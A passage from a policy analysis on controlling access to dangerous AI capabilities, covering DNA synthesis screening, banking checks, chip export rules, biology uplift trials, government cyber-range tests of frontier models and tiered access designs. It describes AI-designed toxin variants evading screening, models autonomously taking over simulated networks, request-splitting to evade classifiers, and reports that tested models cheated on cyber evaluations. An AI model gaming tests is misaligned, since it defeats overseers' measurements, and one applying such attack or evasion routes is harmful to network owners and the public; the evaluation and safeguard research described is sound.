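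AI could also be used to design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many of the variants, and some programs missed far more than others. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs, the team worked with four synthesis companies on a repair before publishing. The repaired programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function.

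The researchers used computers to predict which variants would work and made none of them, so they may have overstated the danger. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) notes that laboratory tests have confirmed that only some such designs function. The 97% figure has the same limitation, and it applies to the design tools of the time.

The study is also an example of access control that apparently worked. The team told the companies about the flaw before making it public. It then deposited the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva that decides which researchers may see them. The repair depended on cooperation between competitors. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a follow-up by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), has co-authors at the rival suppliers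 Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and at several makers of screening software.

Better design tools will probably make screening harder. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes that programs predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles, starting with toxins because their functions are the most tractable. Benchtop synthesisers are a more immediate problem because they let laboratories make their own DNA, so no outside company sees the order or checks the customer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends building tamper-resistant screening into the machines, along with user authorisation and regular updates. This would restore some control, but the safeguards would have to work on the customer's premises.

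The law on gene synthesis screening is much less developed than the technology. In the United States, a 2024 framework from the White House science office told recipients of federal research money to buy only from providers that screen, but it did not cover purchases made with private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory through a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. The British government published voluntary guidance for providers in October 2024.

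This hesitation is partly because a provider that screens carefully has costs that a careless competitor avoids. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated software that keeps customers' orders confidential, and suggests that governments may be more willing to regulate once doing so no longer puts their own companies at a disadvantage. They could then settle who is liable if someone misuses an order. The paper predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, although protein design will gradually make it less effective.

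Dangerous DNA orders and dangerous requests to an AI model are hard to screen for similar reasons, since customers can disguise either or split it among several suppliers. However, a DNA provider can hold an order for days while someone calls the customer, who still needs a laboratory to use the DNA. A hosted model normally answers in seconds, and its answer may be the last thing an intruder needs. Cybersecurity also has no equivalent of a list of known pathogens, since an engineer at a water utility and an intruder attacking it would submit the same code.

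### Banking

Many proposals for customer checks in AI borrow from banking. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. The system would check the identity of buyers of computing power, and its sequence of rules, enforcement and audits is modelled partly on anti-money-laundering controls.

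In most countries, banks must verify new customers' identities, find out who really owns corporate customers, monitor transactions, and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Banks that don't comply can face large penalties. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving some $18 trillion of transactions outside its automated monitoring over six years.

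LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated in 2023 that financial institutions worldwide spend $206 billion a year complying with rules against financial crime, though the company sells compliance products and has an interest in a high estimate. The US Government Accountability Office studied 11 American banks in 2020 and found that the direct cost of these rules was about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest, but less than 1% at the three largest. An identity requirement for AI platforms would probably also take up a larger share of expenses at small platforms than at large ones.

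The results look poor by comparison. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. Europol estimated that EU authorities finally confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), calculated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

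These figures measure what governments recover, not what customer checks prevent. If a fraudster gives up because no bank will open an account, there is nothing to seize. Bank records also help the police convict people whose money they never find. Nobody has a good estimate of how much crime the checks deter, so Pol's conclusion is too strong if it means that the checks achieve almost nothing. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that checking identities keeps most criminals out.

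One weakness is that a criminal can hide behind a company. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* by posing as consultants and emailing more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. Some messages contained obvious signs of corruption or terrorism. International standards required the firms to identify the real owner, yet in 48% of replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens.

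Banking controls also create bad incentives. A bank may be punished for missing a suspicious transaction but seldom for filing a useless report, so it files many. Europol found in 2017 that authorities investigated only about one in ten of the reports they received. Banks also close the accounts of whole groups of customers when checking them costs more than their business is worth, such as charities working in war zones and companies that send migrants' earnings home. AI developers with similar duties might find it easier to refuse small foreign laboratories than to investigate them.

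AI access control has some advantages over banking controls. Few people need help designing a pathogen, whereas almost everyone needs a bank account, so a developer could examine each applicant more closely than a bank can. There are also many fewer frontier developers than banks. Stopping a tenth of attempts to build a biological weapon could be very valuable, even though that rate would be disappointing for money laundering. It would still be unwise to assume that the other attempts would fail, and a customer rejected by one developer can try another or download a model.

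### How chip licences work

Chip controls apply directly to AI, although they were designed mainly to slow China's progress rather than to keep particular capabilities from individuals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Exporters must identify the buyer and intended use, and officials decide whether to allow the sale.

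For a long time, BIS presumed that it would deny export licenses for these chips. In January 2026 it switched to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, and AMD's MI325X. The exporter has to show that the sale won't reduce the supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The US government also takes 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin lines, remain barred.

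The House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that Commerce approved 879,000, about a quarter. Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got all the chips they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000. Over 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military, which Chris McGuire, a former US official, called "astonishing". However, Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* notes that only one of the four Pentagon-listed companies named in the records, Tencent, was on the list when Commerce made its decisions.

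None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and in July the head of BIS told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Sales then grew, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October before stopping all shipments, including those with licences. When the same committee released similar records in 2021, showing $103 billion in licences for sales to two restricted Chinese companies, BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could misrepresent its decisions, according to Bloomberg. That was a fair warning, but without such releases outsiders can't tell how strictly the government applies its rules.

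### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best public estimate of chip smuggling. To compare different chips, it converts their computing power into a number of H100s, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies used in 2023 and 2024. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

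Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first collected indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which together alleged the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect roughly a quarter of smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each, and gave about 700,000. The similar results lend the estimate some support, but the first depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. The total would be only slightly more than what investigators have already found if they catch 80% of smuggling, but several times larger if they catch 10%.

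Other sources support the view that the smuggling trade is large, but they do not establish its exact size. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, but it did not disclose the number of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

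Nvidia disagrees, and its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for an article on restricted chips inside China Telecom's network, that diversion amounted to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". That figure covers only smuggling that has reached court, so it leaves out the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI tried to estimate. Nvidia also has an interest in a low figure.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes the roughly $2.5 billion of servers that an intermediary bought from the roughly $510 million of shipments that prosecutors specifically describe as going to China. The defendants have not been convicted.

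Even so, the controls seem to have had a substantial effect. Epoch AI's median estimate would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the total, including smuggled chips. It would probably have had more if its companies could have bought freely. The controls may also have encouraged Chinese manufacturers, although China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips anyway. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that its next AI chip will be ready three quarters early.

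### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could rent chips did not need to smuggle them. BIS had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but had not made clear whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

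ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third. The size of the revision shows how little anyone outside the data centres knows about these rentals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) argues that the US government can't measure them either unless cloud companies check their customers.

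BIS issued an interim rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre in Johor starts renting computing power above the limit to a Chinese company, this counts as a new transfer that needs a licence. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one.

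The rule works largely through customer checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre identifies its customers and their owners. If the centre can't or won't provide this information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their purpose, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipments monthly.

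Cloud companies had no such duties for years. After the presidential orders of 2021 and 2023, Commerce proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it had not completed the rule when President Biden left office. His AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips worldwide and limited where cloud companies could place them. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and issued guidance that treated training a model for a Chinese company as a warning sign in some circumstances. The November rule formally repeals the Biden rule. Oddly, it does not cover data centres in the United States, so for now a Chinese company can apparently rent computing power in Virginia without the licensed provider it would need in Malaysia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

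The rule may also be vulnerable to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, although companies built data centres on the understanding that it did not.

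An exemption could weaken the rule further. Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests things such as videos and products, needs no licence. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS would need to know what the customer is running as well as who the customer is. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028.

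Enforcement has been unreliable. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), BIS investigated the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. BIS added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies only on 23 November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Congress is considering stricter chip rules, including a permanent ban on sales of, and remote access to, the most advanced chips.

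CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) compares chips to weapons-grade uranium, a scarce material that governments can guard while allowing peaceful nuclear power. The comparison works for large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but not for small groups running an existing open-weight model. They need far fewer chips than the new rule's limit, and the rule isn't meant to stop them.

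### Conditions that recur

The four controls differ in ways that help explain their results.

| Control | Who could supply the thing | What a refusal withheld | Who answered for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Any competent programmer | Software that people could download elsewhere | Exporters, though prosecutors dropped the best-known case |
| Gene synthesis | Dozens of companies, and increasingly the customer's own machine | A physical product | Mostly nobody, because checks were voluntary |
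| Banking | Thousands of institutions | An account that another bank might open | Banks, through fines |
| Chips | A few designers, but many resellers and data centres | Hardware, though customers could rent it abroad | Exporters, and now data centres as well |

Controls are easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, but mainly before the first sale. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but a chip may then pass through a server maker, a shell company and a broker. AI developers that host their own models have more control over who uses them, unless they publish the weights or an approved customer resells access.

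A physical good is easier to inspect, count and seize than software. But because a good can be rented, the government also has to control the service it provides. The encryption rules of the 1990s also had a loophole, because they restricted programs on disk but not in print. In 1997 volunteers used it to take printed copies of PGP's source code to Europe, where they scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program.

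Shared lists matter because one supplier's refusal achieves little if the next supplier doesn't know about it. Gene-synthesis companies can screen orders against shared databases of dangerous sequences, and exporters can check the government's list of restricted companies. But suppliers can't learn from these lists that a customer has just bought a related item from a competitor. AI developers would face the same problem if someone divided a task among several models. Sharing customers' requests would raise the privacy concerns that the free DNA-screening system was designed to avoid.

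Liability gives companies a reason to check, but the banking record suggests that its design matters as much as its severity. Companies that can be fined for inadequate procedures respond by making their procedures elaborate. A regulator that also sent test orders, as the MIT team did, could penalise companies that let them through and credit those that caught them. This would be practical for AI as well, since a regulator can test a model's access controls before any crime occurs.

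Finally, a control needs the cooperation of other countries that have suppliers. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chip-making machines alongside the United States, which makes it much harder for China to replace the chips it can't buy. Encryption makers in 35 countries had no comparable agreement. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so enforcement depends on countries such as Malaysia and Singapore that earn money from the data centres. If a foreign developer offered an equally capable model without checks, users could turn to it to avoid an American restriction on access, much as foreign customers could get stronger encryption elsewhere than Netscape's 40-bit browser offered.

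## Experiments on what AI adds to the abilities of small groups

Restricting access to AI is worthwhile only if AI gives people dangerous abilities they would otherwise lack. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more successful a person is at a harmful task when they add AI to the tools they already have. Measuring it properly requires comparing two similar groups, one with AI and one without. Biologists have made this comparison in a real laboratory, but with models that are now more than a year old. In cybersecurity, the most striking tests measure what a model can do alone, and their results changed sharply during 2026.

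### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

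The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that scientists use in gene therapy and that isn't known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus in cells. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

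Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

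So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks (the core three, plus measuring small volumes of liquid and RNA) in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances, but it probably didn't make them five times as likely to succeed.

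The pooled estimate is more informative than the main comparison because it uses much more of the data. However, the researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. The estimate also excludes effects of the size that most worried forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, but nobody has measured that link.

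### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One likely explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing or watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. If this is the main obstacle, newer models may not help much more, even if their written answers are better.

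The other explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues noticed that models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found frequent errors in the advice recorded in participants' transcripts, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The original trial is therefore less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice by improving their models. But beginners would still have to carry out the advice correctly, and no published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory test with 2026 models.

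Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the full core sequence, even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

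AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone, so the novices were apparently not using them as well as they could have. The 4.16 isn't directly comparable with the 1.42 from the laboratory, because the tasks and the measures of success were different. Still, the results suggest that AI helped more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out.

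Neither study shows what AI adds for a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues suspect that experts benefit more, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. A small group with one competent virologist might therefore gain more than any of the novices did. But it would also need less help, so the net effect on risk is hard to guess.

### Which people a barrier can stop

The laboratory trial covered only part of the route to a weapon. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine their separate tasks into one project. In August 2026 the research organisation RAND published a strategy that covers every step before an attack, from the first idea to weaponisation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that RAND's researchers assessed what different kinds of attacker could do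 at each step, then examined how nine safeguards might slow them.

They concluded that controls on information or materials might stop individuals with few resources. Well-resourced or technically sophisticated groups, including states, might get past any access control, so governments need to deter them by making an attack look riskier and less useful. This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible because a state can employ virologists, run its own laboratories and may be able to train its own models.

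Access rules are therefore most likely to stop the kind of people Hong and colleagues tested, and the 2025 models gave those people only modest help. An access rule would have prevented little at that time. Its value depends on whether newer models help such people more.

In a RAND podcast (2026), Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, describes three ways AI could contribute to biological attacks. It could make existing weapons easier to acquire, help someone get around controls on materials, or help design pathogens that don't exist in nature. The laboratory trial is evidence only about the first. The toxin variants that Wittmann's team used to get past DNA screening are evidence about the second. On the third, scientists have used AI models to design new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. Specialists did the work on both the toxin variants and the viruses, so the results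 show what is technically possible but not how many more people could do it.

RAND also recommends looking for patterns across companies, to catch attackers who split their requests and purchases among several suppliers. This would require a shared system for reporting warning signs, which no single company can build. The strategy concerns pandemics at least ten times as deadly as COVID-19, so its argument for safeguards doesn't necessarily apply to lesser threats.

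### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to go from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

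A month later AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Cooling Tower involves industrial equipment, and the earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers. A developer can evidently make a model much more capable without releasing it under a new name, so a rule that requires testing only at launch could miss an important change.

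AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Their limit is hard to determine because AISI had only six tasks that took experts eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them.

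These early ranges were easier than a well-defended network. AISI gave the model network access at the start. The ranges lacked active defenders and the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and a model that cheats may pass a test without having the skill the test was designed to measure.

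### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a more secure range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. The model must recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which gives it control of that part of the network. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not deliberately leave a route for the attacker to find. They expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

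AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took five hours, the figure used in headlines, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

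Several things made the test easier than a real attack. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in through the company's external computers. The network had automated protection but no security staff, AISI had turned off one important Windows defence for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use. OpenAI's safeguards, which a member of the public using the hosted model would face, were also off.

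According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI calls the results a "floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He also warns that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

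Another set of tests suggests that this is a real limitation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved much more at breaking in than at avoiding detection, which Zero Energy barely tested.

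Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Yet OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its own safety framework. To get that rating, a model must either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular and OpenAI may define "hardened" differently. A law that restricted models able to defeat hardened systems would need to specify a test, or developers and regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

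None of the range experiments had a comparison group of people working without AI, so they don't measure uplift directly. This matters less than it would in biology, because a model can carry out much of a computer attack itself, whereas a biological attack still needs a person or machine to do the laboratory work. Lack of skill may no longer be much of an obstacle for an attacker who is already inside a poorly monitored network and has a model without safeguards. How much AI adds for a team of experienced attackers remains unclear.

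### Which capabilities merit a rule now

The evidence for a dedicated access rule is strongest for AI that can attack whole networks autonomously. A government body found this ability repeatedly under controlled conditions, and its newest test clearly separated one generation of models from the next. The rule should cover the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish, rather than any help with computer security. Explaining a known flaw or reviewing a program is much more common in legitimate work, and the range results provide little evidence about the danger of such help. The rule should also let verified defenders use the strongest models. It may only delay wider access to this ability, since the NCSC expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027.

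In biology, the case for restricting AI help rests more on how many people an attack could kill than on measured uplift. A single successful attack could be catastrophic, and restricting detailed help in building or enhancing a dangerous virus would affect few legitimate users. That justifies a narrow rule, even though the 2025 trial found only a modest effect. The same argument doesn't extend to laboratory help in general, since AI helped the novices most clearly with growing cells, an everyday technique in medical research.

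Either rule would need frequent revision. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, by which time developers had released newer models. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A statutory list of today's dangerous capabilities would probably be out of date within a year. The legislature could instead let a regulator add or remove capabilities as new results arrive, and require developers to provide their models for testing, including models they have substantially updated since release.

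## Tests of filters, identity checks and other access controls

Once a developer or regulator restricts a capability, someone has to separate the people who may use it from those who may not. As with the water utility's software, the text of a request often isn't enough to tell them apart. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies no longer recognise it.

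### How tiered access works

Wybitul proposes that developers sort sensitive topics into categories and decide which credential a user needs for each. A hosted model could then handle a request in five steps:

1. The developer verifies the user. A commercial identity check costs less than $2 per person. For the most dangerous topics, the developer might ask for an official certificate in handling pathogens.
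2. A classifier, usually a smaller AI system trained to recognise certain content, assigns the request or the model's answer to a category.
3. The system compares that category with the user's credentials.
4. It answers, refuses, or passes the request to a weaker model. A refusal can tell the user which credential would unlock the answer.
5. The developer logs the exchange so that its staff can look for patterns or investigate an incident.

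In Wybitul's illustration, anyone can ask about basic biology, instructions for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system refuses borderline requests from unverified users by default. This makes it harder to get around the controls by splitting a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones, which a filter that checks only content would probably let through.

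Anthropic uses several of these steps for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request, along with any files and search results the model reads. Blocked questions about offensive hacking normally go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and those about virology, toxicology or drug design go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice and can turn switching off, in which case the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic does not compare requests to Fable 5 with the user's credentials, so a professor of virology and an anonymous customer face the same limits. Approved users get Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

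Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits help with ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems, and allows benign work such as debugging. The two categories in between are "high-risk dual use", such as writing code to exploit a flaw, and "low-risk dual use", such as scanning public systems. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all of the high-risk category and, as a safety margin, much of the low-risk one. Anthropic lists security assessments of industrial controllers as high-risk, so the water utility's engineer from the earlier example would probably get the weaker model. The company says it will block such work until it can better identify trustworthy users.

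### Building the restriction into the model

A classifier leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so anyone who gets past the classifier can use that knowledge. Wybitul suggests, but did not build, a system that puts it in "expert modules", small parts of the model that activate only when a question needs them. If a virology module activated, a separate system would check whether the user had permission to use it. A user who avoided the check by stopping the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge in it.

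In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built and tested a similar design called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It adds small modules to a language model, one for each sensitive field. A model learns by adjusting its parameters after each batch of text. When a batch is about virology, GRAM always adjusts the virology module, but adjusts the shared parameters only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The other fields' modules stay off. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the virology module, which the developer can later switch on for approved users and off for everyone else.

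The usual standard for removing knowledge is data filtering, which means leaving sensitive text out of the training data. It is robust because the model never learns the material, but a developer that wants to offer five different sets of capabilities has to train five models. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering and three other methods. Two of these fine-tune a general model by training it further on each sensitive field. One fine-tunes a full copy of the model, and the other, LoRA, trains a small add-on. The third, MaxEnt, is meant to make a trained model "unlearn" a subject.

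Their main test used models with 800 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The training data consisted of 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. The researchers scored each model by its "compute ratio":

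compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the tested model's accuracy ÷ the ordinary model's full training

Here "accuracy" means how well the model predicts text in a given field. A ratio of 1 means it does as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and a ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as that model did 60% of the way through training.

GRAM kept the permitted knowledge and removed the rest nearly as well as data filtering did, with a fifth of the training compute. The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages from the removed field. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, but the fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. LoRA matched GRAM in the basic comparison but became less accurate when several add-ons were active at once. GRAM's modules worked well together, so one training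 run with four modules can give 16 combinations of capabilities.

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Its average compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both data filtering and LoRA (lower is better). Data filtering can't exclude a virology paper that nobody has labelled. With GRAM, the virology module apparently absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This would matter because developers train on far more text than they can label reliably.

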